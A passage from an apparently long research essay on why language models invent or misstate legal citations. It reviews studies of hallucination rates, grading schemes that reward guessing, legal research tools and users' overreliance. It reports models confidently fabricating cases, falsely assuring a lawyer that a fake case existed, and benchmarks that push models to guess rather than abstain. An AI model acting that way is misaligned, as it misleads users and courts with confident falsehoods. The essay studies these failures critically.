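*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) came closest to describing a case like *Mata*. The paper, written mostly by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, listed 21 risks and labeled each "observed" or "anticipated".

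Weidinger and colleagues explained why people should expect false statements even from a powerful model. A model estimates how likely a sentence is, and a likely sentence may be untrue. Selecting the training text carefully does not fix this. A model trained only on the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may still assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat". Some of the false citations in the "Varghese" opinion mix real parts in the same way. Weidinger and colleagues concluded that making models bigger would not fully solve the problem.

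Their list names law explicitly. False legal advice, such as about which drugs or weapons a person may own, could lead someone to commit a crime unknowingly or lose money. They labeled the risk "observed", but the incident they described was medical. A test chatbot built on GPT-3 had told a fictitious patient to commit suicide.

An invented source also appears in a made-up exchange about a quarreling couple. The chatbot recommends "physical escalation" and cites a study, "VanDjik, 2021", that does not exist. So fake citations were already familiar enough at one leading laboratory in 2021 to serve as an illustration. Weidinger and colleagues also noted that the publishers Springer and IEEE had withdrawn 120 computer-generated papers full of fake references in 2014.

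They labeled overreliance only "anticipated". They expected people to assume that a program that chats like a human has human abilities, and so to trust it too much, but they noted that there was little research on how people interact with such programs. They also argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to depend on it. If they were right, improving the tools could make the remaining fake cases harder to catch.

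The paper by Weidinger and colleagues contains all the elements of *Mata*, but under separate headings. In its discussion of false legal advice, the person harmed is the user who follows it. The paper does not describe a professional who passes the advice on, under his signature, to a judge and an opponent who had not used the chatbot.

### Galactica's nonexistent papers

Meta gave the clearest public demonstration of invented sources with Galactica, a model its researchers had trained on 48 million scientific papers and other scientific material. They put special markers around every citation in the training text so that the model could supply a reference wherever a user wanted one, and they tested this ability in three ways (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, *Galactica*, 2022).

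| Task | Items | Smallest model correct | Largest model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the paper that introduced a machine learning method or dataset | 644 | 7.0% | 51.9% |
| Do the same for concepts from other fields | 110 | 6.4% | 69.1% |
| Supply the missing reference at a given point in a real paper | 1,869 | 7.1% | 36.6% |

Taylor and colleagues presented these results as a success. Accuracy rose steadily with model size, and the largest model beat the search systems they compared it with, but it still failed to name the right paper in 31% to 63% of the items. The scores do not distinguish real but wrong papers from invented ones, so they cannot be used to calculate a fabrication rate. The team acknowledged the risk, writing that a model that stores knowledge internally may blend pieces of information together. They had also used Galactica to suggest missing citations for their own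 paper.

Meta put a demonstration of Galactica online in mid-November 2022. According to Silicon Republic, the company said Galactica could write scientific papers with relevant references. Vice reported that scientists who tried it found that it attributed nonexistent papers to real researchers. Michael Black, who directs a Max Planck institute in Germany, wrote that every answer he got was wrong or biased "but sounded right and authoritative". Meta took the demonstration down on November 17, after three days. Academics writing in The Conversation later that month saw little use in an explanatory tool whose answers only an expert could check.

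OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen days after the withdrawal. By then, anyone in the industry who followed the news knew that a language model could attach a real person's name to a nonexistent publication.

A year later Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica had been a research project but people had treated it as a product for writing their papers, and that "the gap between the expectation, and where the research was, was too big." She thought it hallucinated less than other models. Meta had released Galactica without a guide to responsible use, and she said the company had since learned to provide one. It required researchers to apply for access to its next model, Llama.

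Her account gives some support to OpenAI's argument for learning from release, since Meta learned something about the public from three days of use that its researchers had not expected. It also weakens OpenAI's claim that it needed the same lesson. The two releases differed mainly in who checked the answers. Galactica's first users were scientists who tested it on subjects they knew and caught the fakes at once, whereas many of ChatGPT's users would be asking because they did not know the answer.

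### OpenAI's warnings to users

When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, the first limitation it listed was that the program "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It gave three reasons why this was hard to fix, all related to training. Trainers had written sample conversations and ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI had then adjusted the model toward the answers they preferred.

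One difficulty was that this process had no source of truth to check answers against. Another was that training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could have answered correctly. The sample answers were also misleading, because the best answer depends on what the model has learned, but the trainers wrote down what they knew themselves. A trainer who supplies an obscure date they happen to know is in effect teaching the model to produce obscure dates whether or not it has learned them.

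OpenAI therefore knew about invention and understood it fairly well. Its post did not mention invented sources, law, or checking answers before using them. It did advertise that the chat format allowed ChatGPT to "challenge incorrect premises", and gave a sample in which ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus, who died in 1506, could not have come to the United States in 2015. But ChatGPT went along with the incorrect premise about bankruptcy and the Montreal Convention in Schwartz's prompts. The company also asked users to report problems it was "not already aware of". It already knew about false answers, so anything it still had to learn about them concerned the people who would read them.

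Most users would have seen the notice in the program rather than the post. Vincent's launch report for The Verge, *OpenAI’s new chatbot can explain code and write sitcom scripts*, quoted its warning that the system "may occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information". He wrote that the program often stated false or invented things as fact, and described an encyclopedia entry it had written on the biologist Carl Bergstrom with several made-up details. He also reported that people were already predicting ChatGPT would replace Google. On January 24, 2023, five weeks before Peter LoDuca filed the invented cases, Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) reported that the program could not distinguish fact from fiction. A lawyer who read past the headlines could have learned this, but not that the program could invent whole court opinions with docket numbers.

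According to an article in Communications of the ACM, ChatGPT made all the same kinds of mistakes as its predecessors. The article adds that more than a million people tried it within days, and that the OpenAI team was reportedly quite surprised by the attention. If that is right, OpenAI knew more about the flaw than about how many people would soon encounter it.

OpenAI published a warning about overreliance in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, but that came out in March 2023, after LoDuca's filing on March 1. OpenAI expected overreliance to get worse as models became more capable and reached more people. It added that GPT-4's errors could be more convincing than those of earlier models, because of their authoritative tone or the accurate detail around them. This describes "Varghese" well, but the report concerned a newer model than the one behind the brief.

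The report is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew in November 2022. The company's staff can hardly have noticed, studied and written up overreliance in a couple of weeks, so some of them had very probably recognized it before March 1, but the publication date doesn't show how long before. The warning was already public during the later part of *Mata*, when Schwartz went back to ChatGPT in April for copies of the opinions.

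The flaw was public, but in a technical document that was not written for ordinary users. OpenAI recommended that developers who build on its models give users detailed documentation of what the systems can and cannot do. For ChatGPT, which OpenAI developed itself, the notice that Schwartz's lawyers later quoted to the court was a single sentence that included the word "occasionally". By then, OpenAI had run nine internal tests of factual accuracy on GPT-4 and three earlier versions of ChatGPT. GPT-4 beat the latest of those versions by 19 percentage points, according to the chart reprinted in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025), but OpenAI commented that GPT-4 "still is not fully reliable".

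### Facts that appear only once

Researchers did not work out a mathematical account of why models invent things until ChatGPT was in use. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions the $5,000 penalty in *Mata* on its first page. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, the model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model that does this well will produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in the collection is true.

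Doing it well here means being calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. The proof covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as a stranger's birthday.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays a billion times, and 200 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't give that birthday. The next mention from the same kind of text is almost the same case, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns someone whose birthday the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised this method of estimating how much is unseen from how much appears only once. A calibrated model has to assign about 20% probability to these unseen birthdays, but it has no information about them, and for each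 person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. When the model generates birthdays, about 20% will therefore be for these people, and nearly all of those will be false.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, most of them at OpenAI, extended the proof to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate obeys

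error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training mentions that are the only one of their kind, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of mentions, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For the birthdays, s is 0.2, E is 364 and N is a billion. With perfect calibration the bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.005, or about 19%. They also proved that a calibrated model need not do noticeably worse than 20%, so the share of facts seen once almost fixes the rate.

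Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for his own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three popular chatbots, asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title, university and year. None of the titles or years was correct.

This explanation probably accounts for invented court cases less well than for invented birthdays. Kalai and Vempala thought that references to publications usually appear many times in the training text, because authors list their work and several indexes cover it. They therefore saw no purely statistical reason for a model to invent references, and suggested other causes, such as limited capacity to store so many titles. Galactica's results are consistent with that suggestion, since the larger models got more references right. Court decisions probably vary in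 how often they appear, since an obscure trial court ruling, unlike *Brown v. Board of Education*, may appear only once or not at all.

Another cause they mentioned is that some prompts have no true continuation, such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". This seems closer to what happened in *Mata*, where Schwartz asked for "more cases" on a point that courts had generally rejected, so there were few or no true answers.

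The proof does not excuse the companies. It applies only if the model is calibrated and the share of unseen facts is larger than the error terms in the bound, conditions that *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, restates. Kalai and colleagues pointed out that anyone could build a program that never hallucinates by giving it a list of questions with their answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else. Companies also train their models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers, which leaves open why so many remain.

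### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the way the field grades its models. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

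Suppose two models can each answer 60 questions correctly on a 100-question test, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a one in four chance of being right. A model that responds "I don't know" to those 40 scores 60, while one that guesses scores 70 on average and gives 30 false answers. The model that guesses ranks higher, so a company that wants to lead the rankings has a reason to train its next model to guess too.

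As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold t in the question and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, with "I don't know" still scoring zero. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 95% sure expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or half a point, so it should answer. At 80% it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, which is a loss of one point, so it should not. On the 100-question test, the model that guessed would now score 70 − 30 × 9, or minus 200, and the model that admitted ignorance would keep its 60.

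This argument about incentives does not show what share of hallucinations they cause. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, applied it to law, where a guess can end up as a citation in a brief. Demir gave six chatbot-style models passages from court opinions, each with several incorrect candidate holdings and the option "none of these". The models picked one of the incorrect holdings in 38% to 86% of cases.

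OpenAI described part of the same trade-off in its launch post, writing that a more cautious model turns down questions it could have answered. It knew in November 2022 that it could reduce false answers by accepting more refusals. Its choice was probably the one users wanted for most uses of a free chatbot, but a refusal would have been far more useful to a lawyer asking for precedents.

### What nobody had measured

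None of the experiments before release involved asking a model for court decisions. The TruthfulQA questions on law covered popular misconceptions, and the Galactica tests covered scientific papers. OpenAI may have counted how often ChatGPT invented a case when a user asked for one, but it did not publish a figure with the launch. That omission is hard to excuse, because a rough count would have been easy to make. Researchers measured error rates on legal questions only later.

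Such a count would not have shown how often people would file cases they had not read. Weidinger and colleagues could only anticipate overreliance, and they were thinking of people who mistake a chatbot for something like a human, whereas Schwartz mistook it for a search engine. A laboratory would also have had to guess how many lawyers check their citations, which courts had never needed to know.

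Years after ChatGPT's release, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a study of nonexistent references in scientific papers, still described the real-world scale of hallucination as poorly understood. Many false references go unrecognized, even though developers tell users to verify what they get and scientific publishing has good indexes and several layers of editorial review.

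## How often models invent or misstate legal authority

The first systematic error rates for legal questions appeared in early 2024, after citations invented by ChatGPT had already reached the courts. Published figures now range from about 1% to 88%, mainly because researchers have counted different things. Some chose a case, asked a model about it and counted the wrong answers. Others had a model draft a court filing and counted the citations to cases that do not exist. A model can be bad at describing cases picked at random and still cite mostly real ones when it chooses which cases to cite.

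### Questions about randomly chosen cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, drew 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts (trial courts, courts of appeals and the Supreme Court). They asked four models 14 kinds of question about these cases. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, and none was connected to a legal database. The easier tasks were to name the court that decided a case or the author of its opinion. The harder ones were to supply a quotation, a precedent the opinion cites, or its central holding, meaning the point of law it decided. The experiment used more than 800,000 queries.

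On nine kinds of question whose answers were already in databases, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 was wrong 88% of the time. "I don't know" did not count as an error, but the models rarely said it. When asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed, the models did about as well as random guessing.

The models did best when asked whether a case existed, partly because they tended to answer yes about any case and every case in the main test was real. In a separate test, they also tended to answer yes about fake cases. ChatGPT's assurance to Steven Schwartz that "Varghese" was real was therefore very weak evidence that the case existed.

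No database held the answers to the other five kinds of question, such as those about a case's facts or central holding, so Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice, with the model set to vary its wording, and had GPT-4 look for contradictions between the two replies. If the replies contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. The method gives only a minimum error rate because it misses cases where both replies are wrong but agree.

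The true rate can be much higher than the minimum. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) looked up every case in Westlaw for 300 of the answers about central holdings. They deliberately favored answers that had passed the contradiction test, and 115 of the 300 had passed it. Only 42 were right.

The 58% is still a poor estimate of how many fake citations to expect in a brief. Most randomly chosen cases are obscure, and the models did better on recent and well-known ones. A chatbot asked for supporting cases can choose famous ones. The figure is more relevant to a person without a lawyer who asks a chatbot to explain a case the other side has cited, since that person can't choose the case. All four models are also long out of date.

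### Research tools with a database

Companies that sell legal research offered a remedy called retrieval-augmented generation. The program searches a database for documents that seem relevant to the question, then gives them to the model along with the question so that the model can answer from their text. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said the technique reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

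In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these products in the spring of 2024 with 202 questions. They publicly registered the questions beforehand to show that they had not kept only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam courses. Another 70 had answers that depend on the court or the date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a mistake about the law for the tool to correct.

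The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support it. For example, if a model was asked whether the Constitution protects same-sex marriage and answered "yes" but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, the answer would count as hallucinated. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. A separate grader, who worked only from the written criteria, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

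| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database, but Ask Practical Law AI did so largely because it often gave no answer. Direct answers from it and from the Westlaw tool were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

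The database did change the kind of error. Magesh and colleagues described 20 of the hallucinations in detail. Nineteen misstate real law, one is an invented paragraph in a real court rule, and none is an invented case. The Westlaw tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a federal question, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented a California precedent on car searches as good law and cited the decision that overruled it.

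The fairness of the test depends partly on the choice of products. In the first version of their study, Magesh and colleagues tested Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by the company's lawyers, and not its Westlaw tool, which searches court decisions. Thomson Reuters had refused them access to the Westlaw tool three times. It gave them access after they published, and the Westlaw tool then hallucinated about twice as often as either of the other products. Part of that gap probably comes from the scoring, since a single false statement meant the whole answer counted as a hallucination, and Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

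The companies and the researchers also meant different things by "hallucination". When LexisNexis released a new version of its tool in 2024, it wrote that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases and laws, while another applied it to any plausible answer that is completely false. Magesh and colleagues replied that, under the narrowest meaning, a tool could answer every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* and still be free of hallucination.

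When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real but unimportant case that a different judge had decided. The link to the case worked, so LexisNexis had kept its promise, but a lawyer who read "hallucination-free" in an advertisement would have expected more than a working link.

The companies could more reasonably object that the questions were unusually hard. Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions on purpose, because those are what lawyers need research tools for, and they do not present 17% to 33% as the rate in everyday use. Only the companies know what their customers ask. The figures refute "nearly zero", but a lawyer cannot use them to predict how often a tool will be wrong on ordinary work, especially with later versions.

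The errors have since reached court. According to Demir, in October 2026 a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues read court filings that judges had criticized, then sorted the false citations into five kinds. The examples below come from real filings, except for the page number, which the researchers altered.

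| Kind of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | The reference leads to no real case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" |
| Case name mismatch | The name and the reference belong to different cases | The reference given for *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Incorrect pincite | The case is right, but the page cited does not contain the point | Page 511 instead of page 514 |
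| Verbatim misquote | The quoted words are not in the case | A sentence on punishing bad faith, attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* |
| Content misrepresentation | The case does not support the point | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule on defamation that it does not discuss |

Non-existent citations and name mismatches are both fabricated citations, as the term has been used so far, and content misrepresentation is the same as misrepresented authority. One citation can contain several of these errors, as many of those in "Varghese" did.

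Lawyers made some of these mistakes before they had chatbots. In federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, Liu and colleagues came across more than ten slips, such as a citation to volume 216 of a reporter where the lawyer meant volume 276. But that lawyer had a real case in mind, and a judge's clerk could probably find it from the name.

### Eight ChatGPT models and 92 court papers

The drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest to what Schwartz did. They took court papers that contained invented citations and worked backward to prompts that could have produced them. One of the 92 prompts asks for an objection on behalf of a woman who a magistrate judge thinks should have to pay the court's fees to sue. It gives her reasons in a numbered list and tells the model to cite relevant cases in support.

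The researchers gave the prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced more than 8,000 citations. The researchers checked them all in CourtListener and Westlaw and counted a citation as false if it led to no real case or to a case with a different name.

About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues estimated that a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 had about a 0.001 probability of arising by chance.

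That probability is a little too favorable to their conclusion. They compared GPT-5.1 with whichever earlier model scored best, and the best of several scores is usually partly luck. The prompts also overlap, since at least two of them concern the same woman's objection with different facts. Even so, a fivefold difference over so many citations is unlikely to be mostly luck.

The experiment cannot show why GPT-5.1's error rate was higher. Obscure cases are harder to get right, but a shift toward citing them would not explain the rise on its own. The GPT-3.5 models cited mostly landmark cases, and their typical case had more than 500 later citations. A GPT-4o model ranged most widely, and its typical case had only 105, yet the GPT-4o models of mid-2024 had the lowest error rates.

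All eight models were free defaults from one company, so people who pay for ChatGPT, or who use Claude, Gemini or a legal research product, may see quite different rates. The main description of the experiment does not mention web search. A model that looks up each case before citing it should invent far fewer. GPT-5.1's 6.57% rate is much more worrying if search was on, because the model could have looked up the cases. If search was off, the rate describes what the model does from memory, and someone using it with search on would probably get better results.

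Liu and colleagues' data do not support their broad conclusion that the problem will not correct itself as models improve. The rate for GPT-5.1 was still only about a quarter of the rate for GPT-3.5, and the newest model tested dates from late 2025. Damien Charlotin credits the fall in new cases during 2026 mostly to better models and tools, but the experiment cannot show whether he is right. It does show that a newer ChatGPT is not always safer for this purpose.

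### What the rates mean for a whole brief

A lawyer needs to know whether a whole brief is clean, because one invented case is enough to bring a sanction. The eight models wrote about 11 citations per document on average, so ten is a realistic number to work with. If each citation has a probability p of being fake, the chance that it is real is 1 − p. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are real is (1 − p)^10, and the chance of at least one fake is

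1 − (1 − p)^10

For GPT-5.1, the chance that a given citation is fake is 0.0657. The chance that all ten citations are real is 0.9343^10, or about 0.51, which leaves about a 49% chance of at least one fake.

| Model | False citations | Average number of fakes in ten | Chance of at least one in ten | Chance of at least one in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 2.5 | 94% | 99.7% |
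| Best GPT-4o | 1.23% | 0.12 | 12% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 0.66 | 49% | 74% |

Even a low rate of invented citations can therefore leave a brief with a high chance of containing at least one. For a ten-citation brief to have a 95% chance of containing none, the model would have to invent no more than about one citation in 200.

The 49% figure is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate, because the errors are probably not independent. A model that has no real cases to cite on one question may invent most of its citations there, as ChatGPT did in *Mata*, and make no errors on an easier question. When fake citations cluster, fewer briefs contain any, but those that do contain more. At the extreme, where each brief's citations are either all fake or all real, only 6.57% of GPT-5.1's briefs would contain a fake.

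However, newer models put more citations into each document, so the number of fakes someone has to find does not fall as much as the rate. The calculation also leaves out misquotes and misrepresented cases, which the experiment did not count.

### When none of the choices is right

The best reply to Schwartz's requests would have been that few or no cases fit. Demir's October 2026 multiple-choice experiment tested whether newer models would give that kind of reply. It used CaseHOLD, a set of passages from real court opinions. In each passage, the court cites a case and states its holding in parentheses. The model sees the passage without the holding and must pick it from five similar ones.

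Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings was correct. He randomly chose 1,670 of the 5,314 passages and replaced the correct holding in each with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. He tested six chatbot-style models, several of them from 2026.

| Model | Right on the original test | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
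|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Random guessing among the six options would select a holding 83% of the time when none was right. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-4o-mini did about as badly, although both were far better than chance at finding the right holding when it was there. Accuracy on the original test does little to predict how often a model will choose a holding when none applies. Claude Haiku 5.5 was slightly more accurate than GLM 5.3 Flash on that test but much more likely to make this error.

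Demir also tested a different kind of model, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, chose a wrong holding in only 30% of the passages that had no right one, but it also chose "none" for 26% of the passages that did. A lawyer using it would therefore do a lot of unnecessary research. Many lawyers would accept that, because missing a holding does much less harm than putting a false one in a brief.

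The results probably understate how well the best current AI performs. Demir tested mostly inexpensive models, and none of the 2026 models was its maker's strongest. Many current models can reason in writing before they answer, and he used the lowest setting above none that each model offered. More reasoning might have helped, though he cites earlier research in which training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer. The task was also multiple choice, and every question included a tempting wrong answer. An open question gives the model no such list, so the 38% to 86% range doesn't measure the share of false citations in real use.

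### Why a misrepresented case is harder to catch

A reader who knows no law can catch an invented case by looking up the citation, but catching a misrepresented case requires reading and understanding the relevant part of the opinion. Courts often describe an argument before rejecting it, so a careless reader who searches the opinion for a key phrase may find it and not notice that it isn't the court's view. In one of the errors Magesh and colleagues found, the Westlaw tool reported that a court had recognized players' rights in what they created in the online game *Second Life*, but the court was only describing what the company behind the game had announced.

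An accurate description of a real legal authority can also mislead if the authority does not apply. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a person who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A chatbot could say yes and cite a real appeals rule that sets a 30-day limit. But the next part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the answer would be wrong. This mistake would only make the person hurry, but the reverse mistake could make someone miss the deadline to appeal.

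Magesh and colleagues several times found the Westlaw tool stating a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the software was hiding citations that Westlaw had flagged as bad law but leaving the statements in place. That would leave readers with no citation to check for the claims most likely to be false.

This kind of error is also harder for programs to detect. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 to check excerpts from briefs, it found every non-existent case and mismatched name but missed 17% of the misrepresented holdings. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, made the task easier by giving seven models the full text of each decision. They tested the models on 3,396 short claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court, after altering most of the claims with another model's help. Some of the altered claims reversed the outcome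 or credited the dissent with the majority's view, and others added a detail or a precedent that was not in the decision.

The best models judged up to 97% of the claims correctly, far better than models do when they describe cases from memory. But even they sometimes accepted claims that the decision did not support. They detected claims that contradicted the decision more easily than claims it did not address. This makes sense because a single sentence can show a contradiction, while confirming that something is missing requires reading the whole decision.

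By October 2026, misrepresentation also appeared in 933 of the 2,203 court matters in Charlotin's database, according to Demir. That share probably understates the problem, since judges and opponents notice invented cases more easily than misrepresented ones. A low rate of invented citations, such as GPT-4o's 1.23%, is therefore only weak evidence that a brief is sound.

### What testers could have measured before release

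A laboratory could have run most of these tests before the public had ChatGPT. Dahl and colleagues needed a model, public records about court cases and a way to send many questions automatically. Developers outside OpenAI had been using GPT-3 since 2020, so even they could have tried something similar. CaseHOLD consists of opinions from before 2021, and adding a "none of these" option requires no knowledge of how people use chatbots.

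Liu and colleagues relied on the public release of chatbots, because they built their prompts from papers that people had filed. But a tester could have thought to ask for a brief with supporting cases without seeing those filings. If the first ChatGPT was no better than the GPT-3.5 models they tested, someone who asked for one case on each of 20 legal questions would have had a 99.7% chance of getting at least one fake, and a law student could have checked all 20 citations in an afternoon.

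Outside researchers had less opportunity to test the commercial research tools. The companies could have measured their own error rates before selling the tools, but Magesh and colleagues could test only what the companies let them use. Releasing the products helped because customers' access made it possible to check the advertising independently. But a company can also give researchers access before it sells a tool, so this supports outside testing more than early release.

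Release also shows how people without legal training phrase their questions. Lou and Shin (2026) point out in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that the standard legal tests give a model only the relevant facts, in a sensible order. People who represent themselves often bury the important fact in a long story, leave it out, or start from a mistaken idea of the law. When Lou and Shin rewrote law school exam questions to resemble what such people write, the three models they tested did worse. The prompts in the ChatGPT experiment were also tidy, with numbered facts and the right name for each document, so the 6.57% figure may be too low for many of the people who used GPT-5.1 without a lawyer.

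Even this was partly foreseeable. Lou and Shin took much of their description from a survey of federal judges and court clerks about the papers that people file without a lawyer. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, published the survey in 2011, so a laboratory could have used it to start writing realistic prompts more than a decade before ChatGPT.

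## Why lawyers and litigants did not check

When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft court papers, about one citation in 15 was false. False citations would do no harm in court if filers looked up every case, so many people blame the harm on overreliance. Experiments do show that people readily accept wrong answers from a chatbot. "Overreliance" covers both the lawyer who has never heard that chatbots invent cases and the lawyer who knows but doesn't bother to check. A warning could help the first but would do nothing for the second.

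### Accepting a machine's wrong answer

In 1996, long before chatbots were released to the public, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. It can cause errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they do the wrong thing because the machine suggested it. A lawyer who files an invented case on a chatbot's suggestion makes an error of commission.

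Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how far people go along with a chatbot. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny, which they consider a broader habit than automation bias. Across three experiments, a total of 1,372 people answered seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

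Some participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, the 121 people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the answers right. The 238 people with access to it got 71.0% right on questions where it was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident in their answers than the people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

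Participants did not have to open the chatbot, and did so on about half of the questions. When they opened it and it was wrong, most of them followed it:

| Experiment | Condition | Followed the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No time limit or reward | 79.8% |
| 2 | No time limit | 74.6% |
| 2 | 30 seconds per question | 72.3% |
| 3 | No reward or feedback | 80.0% |
| 3 | Reward and feedback | 57.7% |

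These percentages overstate the chatbot's influence, because many participants would have given the tempting answer anyway. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure. Participants opened the chatbot on about half of the questions, so the drop on those questions was probably nearly twice as large.

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants with only 30 seconds followed wrong advice no more often than those with unlimited time, although lawyers often blame haste. The hurried participants did get more answers wrong, with or without the chatbot. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a chance at $20 for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the others. They received both the money and the feedback, so it is unclear whether one or both helped. A lawyer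 has plenty to lose but gets no such feedback, and may first learn that a case is fake when the other side or the judge looks it up.

The puzzles also differ from legal research in how people can catch an error. Participants could do so only by thinking again, and the researchers told those who took part online not to use other aids. A lawyer can catch an invented case just by typing the citation into a database. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people accept a chatbot's answer too easily, but weak evidence of how often they would skip a simple search.

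### Who has to answer for the check

In *When Humans Stop Thinking* (2026), the marketing researchers Le and Kunz studied "AI complacency", their term for an employee's tendency to intentionally leave AI output unchecked even when it contains systematic errors. They ran six experiments with 1,370 participants and found that the main cause was that nobody held people accountable for monitoring the output. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* described a March 2026 paper, evidently this one, as a finding about service workers, but only one of the six experiments, with 160 participants, used service employees.

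*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, supports the same conclusion. Participants said they checked AI output against laws, government reports and other primary sources before using or sharing it, especially when they expected outsiders to ask where a claim came from. They were describing their own habits, so they may have overstated how much they check.

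On this evidence, lawyers should be among the most careful users, because they sign what they file and send it to an opponent whose job is to find fault with it. But although signing makes a lawyer answerable to the court, it doesn't determine who in the office will look up the cases. Many of the lawyers who filed fake citations had assumed that someone else had checked them.

### What lawyers told the courts

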